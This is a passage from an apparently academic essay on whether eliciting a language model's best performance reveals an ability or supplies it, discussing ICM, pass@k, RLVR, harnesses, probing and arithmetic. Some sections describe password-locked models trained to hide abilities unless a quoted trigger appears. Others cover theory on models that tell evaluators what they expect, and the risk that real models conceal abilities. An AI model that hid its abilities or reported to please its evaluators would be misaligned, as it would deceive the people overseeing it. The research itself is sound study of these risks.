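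Wen and colleagues tested ICM on pretrained Llama 3.1 models with no further training. The models had to judge solutions to school math problems (GSM8K) and answers to TruthfulQA questions. They also had to judge which of two assistant responses was more helpful and harmless (Alpaca) and which of two blog posts a man had written. The table compares ICM with CCS and with fine-tuning on labels from outside the model.

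| Task | ICM | Outside labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
| Alpaca | 68.0% | 65.5% | 53.0% |
| Author's gender | 79.7% | 80.5% | — |

The outside labels came from individual human annotators for Alpaca and were the correct answers for the other tasks. People labeled only 60% of the blog posts correctly, so ICM drew out an ability that human labels would have obscured. Wen and colleagues also used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of responses, then used those labels to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it matched an assistant trained with production-quality human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on math and coding.

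The TruthfulQA result is the best evidence that coherence can favor truth over a popular error. The questions are about things many people get wrong, yet ICM's labels were nearly as useful as the correct ones, possibly because misconceptions about different subjects have little in common and so don't help the model predict one another. ICM also did only moderately worse when all of its starting labels were wrong, which suggests the search isn't just building on a lucky start. The models may have seen the benchmark's answers in training. Wen and colleagues couldn't check this, but they point out that the same models scored close to chance when simply asked.

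Wen and colleagues also built a task on which ICM was bound to fail. They had a model write pairs of poems in which only one poem mentioned the sun, and they always labeled that one as better. The prompt asked only which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because a language model's judgment of a poem doesn't depend on whether it mentions the sun. They conclude that the method can't elicit a concept unless it is *salient* to the model, meaning that the model readily uses it for the task.

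It would be strange to conclude that the model can't tell which poem mentions the sun. An evaluator could presumably get the right answers by writing "The better poem is the one that mentions the sun", which states the standard without marking any poem. Such an instruction falls between a full answer key and no guidance. It isn't enough for a competence claim about "+", though. If an evaluator writes "Use ordinary addition" and the model answers 38, that may only show that it can follow the instruction. If it answers 28, it may have misunderstood "ordinary addition", as Kripke's skeptic would point out.

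Stating the standard doesn't always work either. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested CCS, a relative of ICM that needs less compute, and several other methods on harder datasets. In one, the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, but most methods sorted them by political leaning instead. The paper also tried training sets in which almost every example had the same label, and sets that mixed math problems with political opinions that have no correct answer. No method did reliably well on any of these challenges, and combining methods helped only partly.

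The procedure Canavan and colleagues used also shows how hard it is to avoid using the answer key altogether. They took activations from whichever layer gave CCS its best results on the unmodified math problems. For the fully unsupervised probes, they decided which direction meant "true" by checking which one scored better. They made these choices to give the methods a fair chance, but the methods still performed poorly.

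### Where the supervision comes from

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail et al., 2026) offers a theory of why ICM and similar methods work. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of their joint probability. That joint probability is the model's probability for the first answer, multiplied by its probability for the second given the first, and so on. In a coherent set, each answer helps to predict the next, so the model can describe the whole set briefly. The paper argues that the missing supervision is already in the model, which learned during training what people tend to write.

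Qiu and colleagues prove that a method that prefers answers with short descriptions has the best worst-case guarantee when it measures length with the probability distribution closest to the one that generated the data. A trained language model is the best available approximation of that distribution. The theorem covers cases where the evaluator also has some labels, and the researchers only conjecture about when a method can work without any.

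The theorem also defines "accuracy" as the probability that an answer matches one drawn from the process that generated the data. A coherent model will tend to add correctly if that process produces correct sums, but if it produced carryless sums, those would count as accurate and the theorem would favor them. People who write down sums usually get them right, so the theory gives a good reason to expect coherence to favor addition in an actual language model. However, we know that people usually get sums right only because we can add and check their answers.

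### What the impossibility result proves

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that a large class of training methods can't guarantee that a model will say what it believes, so evaluators can't rely on those methods to avoid these difficulties. They call an answer *truthful* if it is true, and *honest* if it is the one the model considers most probable. A soccer referee who trusts a mistaken linesman, for example, makes an honest call that isn't truthful.

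Suppose an engineer trains a model to judge whether code is correct. The engineer's feedback is always right during training, but the engineer would miss some subtle bugs. The model might learn to report whether the code is correct, or it might learn to predict what the engineer would say. Friedl and colleagues call the second kind of model an *evaluation simulator*. Both kinds get full marks in training, and they give different answers only when the engineer is wrong.

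The main theorem turns this example into a general result. It says that a training method *may* produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest model if

- the training rewards answers that match the evaluator's best guess,
- the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, and
- the method is indifferent between all models that perform optimally in training.

In the proof, the evaluator is always right during training, so rewarding true answers and rewarding agreement with the evaluator favor exactly the same behavior there. A model that aims at agreement everywhere is then optimal in training. The method doesn't favor one optimal model over another, so it may produce this one. A companion theorem covers evaluators who make mistakes during training. If the model can learn to predict those mistakes and some technical conditions hold, *every* model that performs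 optimally will be an evaluation simulator.

Friedl and colleagues show that honesty isn't guaranteed even under assumptions that favor the evaluator. They assume that the model and the developers divide the world into the same variables, and that each question refers unambiguously to one of them. Their theorem therefore doesn't cover the case where a model means something else by "+".

The theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It gives no estimate of how likely an evaluation simulator is, and it relies heavily on the third condition, that training is indifferent between all optimal models. Real training methods aren't. If honest reporting is easier to learn than predicting an evaluator, they may usually produce it, though nobody has shown that they do. The result also doesn't cover training that uses evidence from inside the model, which Friedl and colleagues suggest as a way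 forward. The main theorem doesn't cover ICM either, because ICM's labels don't come from an evaluator.

Although the theorem is about training, the same reasoning applies to choosing a prompt by its score. Suppose one prompt gets a model to say what it considers true and another gets it to say what the evaluator expects. If the answer key contains only questions that the evaluator can answer correctly, the two prompts will get the same score, however long the key is.

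### A neutral description and a reason to trust it

An evaluator can easily describe favorable conditions for a language model without mentioning the right answers, despite Kripke's doubts. For example, the instruction "Take the most common of 101 answers, with 10,000 tokens of reasoning each" mentions no sums, and like Warren's normal conditions, it is the same whichever function the evaluator has in mind. It also meets Boghossian's requirement that the description not mention beliefs or meanings, although someone has to decide which outputs count as the same answer. But no description of this kind can meet his other requirement, that the conditions rule out error.

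Greedy decoding, voting and coherence can each be specified without an answer key, but trusting one of them is much harder to justify. They all favor the answers the model is already inclined to give. To argue that those answers are usually true, an evaluator has to cite either past scores or the quality of the training text, and both require someone who knows some answers.

The answers used to choose the conditions needn't be the ones in dispute. An evaluator could choose the conditions using questions about chemistry, history and grammar, then apply them to sums without consulting an arithmetic answer key. If the chain-of-thought prompt does best on those other subjects, the evaluator has a reason to use it for 19 + 19 that doesn't depend on 38 being correct. The rival who prefers carryless addition has no similar reason to use the direct prompt. Fixing the conditions this way also prevents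 the same model from being credited with both addition and carryless addition.

I think this is the best way to reduce the circularity, and people already do it when they calibrate an instrument on known samples before measuring unknown ones. But conditions don't always transfer between tasks. Longer reasoning helps with some tasks and hurts with others, and when Canavan and colleagues trained probes on easy labeled comparisons of numbers, the probes didn't work reliably on the study's harder datasets. Guardo's question about Warren's theory also applies here. Why should the conditions that produce true answers about chemistry determine which rule a model follows when it sees "+"?

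An evaluator can at least test whether they really accept a neutral description of good conditions. Suppose the direct prompt had worked best for chemistry, history and grammar, and with that prompt the model then answered 28 to 19 + 19 and dropped the carry in all the other sums too. The evaluator could conclude that the model follows the carryless rule. If they instead reject the direct prompt for arithmetic only because 28 is wrong, they are again using the answer key to choose the conditions.

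## Whether elicitation reveals an ability or supplies it

Good conditions can be described neutrally and still include too much help. If prompts state the sum, as Harding and Sharadin's do, a program that only copies text can pass any addition test, and with enough help no system fails. Behavior under the best elicitation is therefore informative about a model only if the help has an upper limit.

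The limit has to depend on the help itself, not on whether the result looks right. Suppose an evaluator shows a model a few solved sums and then asks it for 19 + 19. If they call the solved sums a reminder when the model answers 38 but a lesson when it answers 28, they are using the answer key again.

### How much of the answer the help carries

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) suggests an informal limit on elicitation. A model has a capability if it shows that capability with some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that doesn't effectively provide the capability. In the paper's example of translating single French words into English, the prompt may tell the model to imitate a professional translator but may not include a French–English dictionary.

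Most help falls between revealing an ability and supplying it, and can be roughly ordered by how much information it gives about the answer. Rewording "23 + 34" as "the sum of 23 and 34" gives none. Worked examples give a little, since they show the format and the task. But a single example that requires carrying also shows the model which of two rules to use, and a prompt listing all 8,100 two-digit sums would reduce addition to lookup. A hint gives information about the specific question. Two-digit sums range from 20 to 198, so "the last digit is 7" cuts the possible answers from 179 to 18.

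It is harder to say whether tools and fine-tuning reveal an ability or supply it. A calculator produces the whole answer once the model has entered the right numbers, while a notepad only gives the model space to work. Fine-tuning data can contain anything from one example of the format to thousands of answers, and because training stores these in the weights, nobody can see them in the prompt.

Even an ordinary question can supply the answer it is meant to elicit. In *Learned but Not Expressed*, Shigemura (2026) collected 300 stories and pieces of advice from three chatbots and found none in which a miracle or an unexplained coincidence solved the problem. When asked for examples of such solutions, the models gave them in 80% to 87% of trials. Shigemura concludes that the models have learned these solutions but withhold them. The models surely have learned about miracles, but one of the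 two prompts asked for explanations "such as supernatural intervention or unexplained coincidence", so a model could have passed on that prompt by repeating its wording.

### Any success in k attempts

Sampling many answers seems to involve no help at all, because the prompt stays the same. Evaluators often count a question as solved if any of *k* answers is correct, a score they call *pass@k*. If a model solves a question with probability *p* on each independent attempt, then

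pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that fails a problem 99 times in 100 has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.99^256) of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. A program that guesses at random on a multiple-choice question with four options has about a 99% chance of answering correctly at least once in 16 attempts.

The help comes from using the answer key to pick the right answer out of 256. A majority vote over the same answers would almost never return an answer that the model gives 1% of the time, unless its wrong answers were very scattered. Picking one of 256 answers can supply up to 8 bits of information, since 2^8 = 256, while identifying one of the 179 possible sums of two two-digit numbers takes at most 7.5 bits. The key can therefore supply all the information needed to identify the correct sum. For example, a program that answers 20, then 21, and so on up to 198 will get every such sum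 right within 179 attempts without doing any addition.

Researchers have nevertheless used such scores to define capability. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) treats a question as within a model's range if *p* exceeds a small threshold, typically between 0.001 and 0.01. This threshold excludes flukes on open-ended problems, but the random guesser easily exceeds it on a multiple-choice test, so a sensible threshold has to depend on how likely a guess is to succeed. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026), a paper on AI agents, calls the share of tasks an agent completes at least once in three runs the "capability ceiling" and the share it completes all three times the "reliability floor". For a model that succeeds half the time on every task, the ceiling is 87.5% and the floor is 12.5%.

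Pass@k is less suspect when the person using the model can check answers too. Someone who wants a program that passes certain tests can run 256 candidates through them and keep one that works. The score is then evidence of what the model and the tests can do together. It is much weaker evidence of what a model can do when it must answer a patient's question in one attempt.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds reasoning ability

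The choice of *k* is central to a dispute over whether training a model to reason gives it new abilities or only brings out those of the *base model*, the model before that training. The dispute concerns *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), in which a model attempts problems, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. RLVR raises scores, often by a lot.

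In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

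The curves can cross in a simple hypothetical case. Suppose the base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, while the trained model always solves the first and never the second. With one attempt, the base model scores 5% and the trained model 50%. With 256 attempts, the base model scores almost 100% and the trained model still scores 50%. Comparing the two models at their best therefore requires fixing *k*, the number of attempts.

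To check whether lucky guesses had inflated the base models' scores, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to grade-school problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. At least one correct answer rested on correct reasoning for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. This is good evidence against guessing, at least on easy mathematics. They also found that the base model gave high probability to the trained model's solutions to two competition problems. They conclude that the trained models' reasoning comes from the base models and stays within their limits.

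The claim that an ability is "already in the base model" needs a limit on the number of attempts, because a language model gives every possible text some probability, however small. Yue and colleagues concede that with an astronomically large *k* even random words would eventually form a correct solution, but reply that the base models succeeded at *k* = 128 or 1,024, which people can afford. This limit is sensible in practice, but it depends on the price of computing.

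*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that a fall in pass@256 can hide new abilities. During training, a model typically makes eight attempts at each problem. If one succeeds, the best estimate of its chance of success per attempt is 1/8, which already puts pass@256 at almost exactly 1. Further training on that problem can barely raise the score, but it can make the model's answers less varied, which lowers pass@256 on other problems. In the paper's experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, extending training from five passes through the problems to twenty raised the one-attempt score on two harder benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

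When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. They also found that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during ordinary training, though a larger number stopped being solvable. The first result shows that RLVR need not narrow the range of problems a model can solve. The second is weaker evidence of new ability, because a model with a 0.001 chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all 256 attempts about 77% of the time. The base model may already have been able to solve some of these problems.

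*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers an explanation that partly supports both sides. If a solution takes many independent steps, the chance of getting them all right is the product of the chances for each step. A model that gets each of 20 steps right 60% of the time solves the problem about once in 27,000 attempts. If training raises that rate to 90%, the model succeeds 12% of the time. Training has added no new kind of step, but it has made a practically unsolvable problem solvable. Whether this counts as a new ability depends on whether "ability" means taking the individual steps or solving the whole problem.

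Other replies propose conditions under which each result should occur. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that training helps if the model's most common answer is correct, and hurts if the correct answer is present but less common. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) offers a theorem under which the curves must cross in some circumstances and don't cross in others. Yue and colleagues could therefore both be right along with a rival group that found lasting gains from longer training. A review, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), describes a current consensus that the success of reinforcement learning is "highly contingent" on how close a task is to the limit of what the base model can do. Training sharpens the model's choices on problems the base model already solves, but may unlock new behavior near that limit.

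Yue and colleagues did find that *distillation*, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, expanded a model's range. Their distilled model beat its base model at every *k* they show. This fits the ordering by information. A reward provides at most one bit, whether an attempt was right, and it is useful only if some attempt succeeds. A teacher's solution can include steps that the model would hardly ever have found.

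### Models trained to hide an ability

The dispute is hard to settle because nobody knows independently what the base models could do. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by deliberately hiding abilities in the models they tested. They trained each model to imitate a strong model when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker one when it didn't. The password was usually "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", placed before and after the problem. They then tried to recover the strong performance without the password.

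Greenblatt and colleagues did this for programming, mathematics, explaining errors in code, and multiple-choice questions. In the programming test, with its ability hidden, a model with 7 billion parameters performed about as well as one with 1 billion. Fine-tuning on good solutions recovered nearly all the hidden performance in three of the four tasks. When the answers were long texts, a single solution was often enough to recover most of it, but the multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. On explaining errors, training on reference explanations left performance well below the strong model's, but training on the strong model's explanations nearly closed the gap.

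The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When the solutions came from a mediocre model, Llama 7B, the locked model ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below its own performance with the password, however many solutions it saw. Copying the examples can't alone explain how it surpassed Llama 7B, so fine-tuning must have revealed some ability the model already had. But an evaluator who had only those examples would have underestimated the model.

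Greenblatt and colleagues also tried training the model without good examples, using only rewards for correct answers. One method generated 640 solutions, trained the model on the best 64, and repeated this 50 times. It recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and explaining errors. It did worse in mathematics because the 1-billion-parameter model being imitated was so bad at it that there were few correct solutions to reward.

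These models are now old and small, and hidden abilities may be easier to recover in the laboratory than elsewhere. The researchers deliberately trained the strong behavior in, which probably made it easier to elicit. In a separate experiment, tiny networks that learned the password rule from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as those that learned it later. Greenblatt and colleagues also warn that a real model might hide an ability behind a more complicated rule, or never show enough of it for rewards to reinforce.

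The experiment avoids the circularity because the researchers built the model to perform well when the prompt includes the password. They can therefore measure how much of that performance each method recovers without it. Researchers have no such password for an ordinary model. If fine-tuning raises the score, it may have unlocked the ability or taught it, and if the score stays low, the model may lack the ability or fine-tuning may have failed to reveal it. Evaluators can use the laboratory results to decide which methods to try first, but not to determine what abilities a new model has.

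Even in the laboratory, elicitation experiments establish only what the model *can* do. Suppose a model is trained to add normally with a password and to drop every carry without it. Its makers know that it can answer 19 + 19 with either 38 or 28. But they can't say which rule it really follows when it sees "+" unless they decide that its behavior with the password is what counts.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

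The same issue arose in September 2026 with one of the strongest models available. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two scores for the model on the same day, 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

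The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models. A model can carry notes from one move to the next, but it has to decide what to write down. The Provider Adapter also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and uses *compaction*, which summarizes a long history instead of dropping the oldest part. ARC Prize tested both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
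|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

On one reading, the Standard harness hid an ability that Astra had. OpenAI had argued the same about an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, two months before. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also cut off the oldest moves. Keeping the reasoning and using compaction raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher score, but a model's forgetting its plan after each move looks like an auxiliary factor.

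The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives the other reading in its title. It points out that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and no reasoning effort, 34 points more than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. This result also fits poorly with OpenAI's explanation, because with reasoning effort set to none, there was presumably little private reasoning to preserve. Something else in the adapter, perhaps compaction, must then account for much of the gain. ARC Prize's results don't separate the effects of preserved reasoning and compaction.

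Still, the adapter contains no information about any game. It preserves only what comes from the model's own play, which makes it more like a notepad than a calculator. On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens, so extra computation doesn't explain its success. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% with similar help. A harness that solved the games by itself should have helped Sol more, though this comparison is loose because the games and software were not identical in the two tests.

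Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the company's own harness raised the score of Anthropic's Opus 5 from 30.16% to 99.95%. This is a vendor's unverified figure, but if it holds up, models that score very differently in a plain harness may score almost the same in richer ones. In that case, either Opus 5 had a hidden ability too, or some harnesses supply much of the ability. In another test, Astra could run code and wrote its own maze solvers and planners. ARC Prize treats that result as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

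Of the two main harnesses, ARC Prize says the Standard one compares models under the same minimal conditions and the adapter measures what a model does with the features its developer built for it. Each supports a different capability claim, and both claims can be true. Whether *Astra itself* can solve the games depends on whether choosing what to remember is part of the ability. ARC Prize thinks a future AI with general intelligence should manage without the adapter. But the people in its tests didn't have to write down their thoughts to keep them, so a comparison with people seems fairer with the adapter.

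### Three proposed limits on help

One way to limit the help allowed in elicitation is to compare it with what it would take to teach the ability from scratch. A single example made Greenblatt and colleagues' model program well. No one learns to program from one solved exercise, so the model must already have had most of the ability. But counting examples is too crude a measure. In the multiple-choice result, the ability was just as certainly present, yet recovering it took hundreds of examples, probably because a choice among four options carries at most 2 bits of information and a whole program carries far more.

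Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, count bits instead. Before the model trains on each example, they record how badly it predicts the correct label, measured as −log₂ of the probability it gives that label. They add these costs up and subtract what the same number of new labels would cost the finished model:

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n · L.

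Here ℓᵢ is the model's loss on the *i*th label, in bits, and *L* is the finished model's average loss on fresh examples. If the losses on five labels are 3, 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 bits, and the average loss on fresh examples is 0.5 bits, the model has absorbed 5.5 − 2.5 = 3 bits of usable information. When labels are chosen by coin flips, the loss is 1 bit per label both before and after training, so the total is about zero. A small total together with a large improvement suggests that the training drew on something already present in the model.

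This measures the amount of help separately from whether the result looks right, as a limit should. But Donoway and colleagues show that a single example can remove many bits of uncertainty about the underlying rule, and that learning the answer format produces a separate early gain. The result also depends on the training method. And a limit on help can't distinguish between two abilities that both need very little of it. If "19 + 19 = 38" is enough to make a model carry and "19 + 19 = 28" is enough to make it stop carrying, both rules pass the test.

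Another proposal is to give the same help to a model known to lack the ability. If a program that can only copy numbers also passes an addition test when given a harness with a calculator, the harness is supplying the addition. Finding a suitable model for comparison is difficult. A network with random weights can't add, but it can't read a prompt either. It would fail even if the prompt included the instruction "output 57", and an evaluator would wrongly conclude that the prompt hadn't supplied the answer.

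In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes trained on labeled examples. A probe for parts of speech, for example, may succeed because the model represents them or because the probe learned them from its training labels. Hewitt and Liang's *control task* assigns each word a random tag that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so "dog" might always be tagged as a verb. The model can't have learned these tags earlier, so any success on the control task must come from the probe's training. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

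| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes score equally well on the real task, but the more flexible one learns arbitrary tags almost as well as real ones, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about the model. An evaluator could test fine-tuning the same way, by checking how well the same training teaches the model something it could not have learned before.

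But low selectivity doesn't prove that the help supplied the ability. *Probing via Prompting* (2022), which replaced the separate probe with prompts to the model, reached 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its result on real ones. By this measure the method was the least selective of those compared, though other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions whether success on random tags comes from the probe alone. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random tags are a poor comparison because they don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is to memorize each word's tag.

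Carryless addition would be a better control for addition than random answers, because it is just as regular and probably much rarer in the training text. If a model learns ordinary addition from ten examples but still can't do carryless addition after a thousand, the ten examples probably revealed an ability it already had. If ten examples are enough for both, the model learns rules quickly or already had both abilities.

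The remaining proposal is to test whether the improvement extends beyond the examples supplied, since stored answers would help only with their own questions. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned locked models on 512 examples from one area and tested them on others. Training on one branch of mathematics recovered performance across the rest, and improvements also transferred between mathematics and programming. Transfer was surprisingly strong even when each area had its own password, although on the multiple-choice questions it varied by subject. Examples from one subject don't contain the answers for another, so this is strong evidence that the ability was already there.

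With an ordinary model the inference is less secure, because a good learner can extract a general rule from examples it has just seen. An evaluator could fine-tune a model on sums that carry only from the last column, then test it on sums that carry from every column. Success would show that the model wasn't just repeating answers from the examples, but not whether it already knew how to carry or had just learned. The model might also do equally well after training on examples with no carrying.

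## Whether errors and internal mechanisms show which rule a model follows

A model's best score doesn't show how it gets its answers, so evaluators can look for further evidence in the mistakes it makes when questions get harder and in the computation that produces its answers.

### Right answers without the right steps

Barman and colleagues think an evaluator should test both whether a model's answers are right and whether it can form a rule and apply it to new cases. They paired each of 214 word problems from GSM8K, a school math dataset, with a new problem that has the same structure but a different story and numbers. In one original problem, Janet gets 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. In the new version, a laboratory makes 347 ceramic blanks a day, keeps 89 for testing and 53 for calibration, and sells the rest for $17 each.

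The model first had to write the formula (a − b − c) × d for Janet's income, with letters in place of the numbers. A second prompt gave the model its own formula and the laboratory's numbers, for which the right answer is (347 − 89 − 53) × 17 = 3,485. In a separate test, the model solved the laboratory problem directly.

Two open models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B, scored almost equally well when they solved the problems directly, at 91.6% and 90.2%. When they had to use their own formulas, they scored 86.9% and 72.0%, a real difference that did not show in the benchmark score. Part of the difficulty was writing a correct formula. Of Qwen3-32B's 28 failures, 18 followed a wrong formula, and the other 10 were among the 191 cases where its formula was correct.

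Writing algebra may be an extra demand, since people can work out a price without it. On 190 simpler problems that needed only addition or subtraction, Qwen3-8B scored 25.3 points lower when it had to answer with a formula instead of a number. Five worked examples in the prompt reduced this gap to 15.3 points, and with the same help several much smaller models did at least as well with formulas as with numbers. Scoring on these problems required an exact match, so an equivalent formula in a different form could be marked wrong. At least some of the gap probably comes from auxiliary factors.

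In another experiment, Barman and colleagues gave models a rule for addition to follow. Each step adds the last digits of the two numbers and any carry, writes one digit of the answer, and passes the shortened numbers to the next step. For 95 + 17, the first step writes 2 and carries 1, the second writes 1 and carries 1, and the last puts the carried 1 in front to give 112. The models had to write out every step and then state the sum.

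Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 sums right when the numbers had five digits, and 39 of 100 when they had 35. But only 24 of the 90 correct five-digit sums came with correct steps. For 55900 + 40560, the model wrote a zero at every step, which would have led to 100000, and then gave the right answer, 96460. Across 1,000 sums of various lengths, it recorded the right carry in 49.4% of steps, about as often as if it had always written the same carry. Only 28 of its 594 correct answers matched the result of its written steps. According to an appendix, a more lenient check "still yields no correct execution", which is hard to reconcile with the 24 correct executions above. Whether the right count is 24 or zero, the model must have found most of its correct answers some other way.

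This prompt was still the best of the three that Barman and colleagues tried on Qwen3-32B for 35-digit numbers. Asking for the sum alone gave 26%, and asking for ordinary step-by-step working gave 14%. An evaluator looking for the best elicitation would therefore choose the prompt with the recursive rule, but would be wrong to conclude from its score that the model adds by following that rule.

The rule a model follows can mean either the function its answers fit or the procedure that produces them. Ordinary and carryless addition are different functions, while adding in columns and counting on an abacus are different procedures for the same function. Qwen3-32B's faulty steps show that it didn't carry out the procedure in the prompt. They are weaker evidence about which function its answers fit, because its short sums were nearly always right.

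The experiments used only open models without a calculator or other tools, and the researchers turned off the Qwen3 models' thinking mode. The same models might do much better if they could reason at greater length, and the results are weak evidence about the strongest current systems.

### A missing rule or a limit on performance

People who can add also make mistakes in 35-digit sums, so Barman and colleagues allow for some errors. They expect a model that has learned a rule to keep following it as the numbers grow, or to get gradually worse because of "performance issues" such as limited memory. They take a sudden collapse in accuracy as a sign that the model never had the rule.

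A simple calculation helps to distinguish a gradual decline from a collapse. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets a sum of n-digit numbers right with probability about pⁿ. Qwen3-32B's score of 90% on five-digit numbers therefore implies a score of about 48% (0.9⁷) on numbers seven times as long. It scored 39%, which isn't clearly worse, given only 100 problems at each length. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct fell from 82% to 0%, when a constant error rate per digit would have left it at about 25%, so by this measure only the Llama model collapsed.

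Even a collapse in accuracy can come from a limit on performance. A pocket calculator with an eight-digit display fails abruptly when a sum needs nine digits, but this doesn't show that it wasn't adding. A language model might similarly lose track of which digits belong in the same column. When Barman and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, to add numbers with up to 20 digits, it got no sums right for numbers with 23 or 24 digits. A version that was also given information about each digit's column, but not about carrying, got 34.2% right.

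Barman and colleagues think the column information guided how the model extended its training examples, and they point out that the model still got most of the longer sums wrong. The scores also fit the explanation that the model had already learned to carry, and that the column information removed an auxiliary factor that had interfered with its performance.

A performance limit better explains some of their other results. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got 99.6% of single calculations right, but only 27.5% of problems that combined up to five of them when it had to give only the final answer. When the prompt listed the same operations but also asked for the intermediate results, it scored 97.2%. The model could evidently do the calculations and combine them, but it needed to write out the intermediate results.

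Barman and colleagues also raised the largest number in each word problem to 13 digits. Qwen3-32B's score with its own formulas fell from 86.9% to 43.5%. It scored only slightly higher, 45.3%, when given the same labeled numbers without having to use its formula. Most of the fall therefore seems to come from arithmetic on huge numbers without a calculator, rather than from difficulty applying a formula.

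Barman and colleagues chose tasks whose correct answers are known independently of any model, so they can say without circularity that models fail to add long numbers. But the scores alone don't show whether a model lacks the rule for addition or has it and fails to apply it. If a model follows a rule that matches addition only up to its training length, its answers beyond that length are correct by its own rule, yet its scores look the same as those of a model that follows the addition rule and makes mistakes.

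We could learn more about which rule a model follows from its wrong answers. A model that drops every carry makes predictable errors, while random slips would be scattered across the columns. Barman and colleagues mainly report how many sums were right, so their results don't distinguish between these possibilities.

### How language models add

Researchers can also look for the procedure inside a model. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama3-8B and three other language models solve short problems such as "226 − 68 =". Llama3-8B represents each number in this problem, including the answer, as a single token, so it has to produce the whole answer in one pass.

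The researchers used *activation patching* to find the parts of the model that matter. They ran the model on one problem, replaced one component's output with its output for another problem, and measured how much the answer's probability changed. The components with large effects form a *circuit*, which accounted for 96% of the model's performance on these problems. In the later layers, where the model forms the answer, about 200 *neurons* per layer were enough. A neuron here is one of the numbers that a layer computes, and 200 is about 1.5% of them.

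Most of these neurons behave like rules of thumb. One activates when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond to patterns such as an even first number. The answer depends on the combined effects of these rules of thumb rather than on any single one.

In a simplified example, a model computes 226 − 68 using three neurons. One adds a point to every number from 150 to 180, another to every number ending in 8, and the third to every number that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only the correct answer, 158, gets all three points. Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics", which is neither a general algorithm nor a memorized table of answers.

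The researchers tested the explanation by switching off all the neurons that belonged to one heuristic. Accuracy, which had averaged 95%, fell by an average of 29 points on the problems that the heuristic covered and by less on other problems. The partial drop makes sense if several heuristics support each answer. But the researchers defined the types of heuristic themselves, so they may have missed patterns that people don't readily recognize. They also warn that models with a separate token for every digit may add differently.

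Anthropic found a different mixture of methods in its Claude 3.5 Haiku model. When the model adds 36 and 59, one path estimates the size of the answer while another works out the last digit exactly, and the two combine to give 95. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives the details, and Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) summarizes them.

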